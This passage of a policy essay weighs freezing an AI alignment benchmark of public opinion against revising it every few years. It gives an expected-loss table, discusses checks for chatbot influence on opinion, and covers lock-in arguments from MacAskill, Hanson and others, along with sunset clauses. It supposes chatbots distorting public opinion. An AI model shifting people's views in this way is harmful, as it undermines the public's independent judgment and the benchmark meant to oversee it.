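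Each revision could also bring in distorted opinion. Suppose developers check for AI influence before they adopt a change, and the check removes a share c of any distortion. With a 25% chance of a 40-point distortion, the first five years add no distortion and the other 45 add an expected (1 − c) × 450 point-years.

| Approach over 50 years | Expected loss in point-years |
|---|---|
| One freeze | 1,250 |
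| Constant updating | 500 |
| Revision every 5 years, no check | 575 |
| Revision every 5 years, check removes half the distortion | 350 |
| Revision every 5 years, check removes all of it | 125 |

Revision without a check is slightly worse than constant updating, but it becomes better once a check removes about a sixth of the distortion. That is a modest requirement, though nobody has shown that any check would meet it. One possible check is to compare heavy chatbot users with people who rarely use chatbots, but the two groups differ in other ways and talk to each other. Another is to have people debate a question for several days without AI and see whether they endorse the change. A strict check could also reject real improvements, which would cause some of the same loss as freezing.

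Revising every five or ten years seems more sensible than revising more often, although these numbers, taken literally, imply a shorter interval. A check based on one year's polls would work badly because sampling error can hide a real shift or look like one.

Some people who worry about lock-in support this kind of arrangement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could be good for an institution to resist all sources of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox, that society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he adds that if lock-in is coming anyway, open-minded and exploratory values are better than narrow ones, but that removing the risk altogether is better still.

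Whoever ran the check would have a good deal of power over which changes in public opinion count. Hanson raises this problem against MacAskill, arguing that a central body strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition could itself cause the lock-in MacAskill wants to avoid. A committee that rejected every change it disliked would make a five-year freeze permanent.

A sunset clause, which Williams recommends for laws in general, would reduce that risk. The benchmark would expire on a set date unless people who had lived with it chose to renew it, so a deadlocked committee would end the freeze instead of extending it. Chatbots may by then have influenced the people who vote on renewal, as supporters of the freeze will object, but the only way to rule that out is to let the public of 2022 decide for everyone who comes later.
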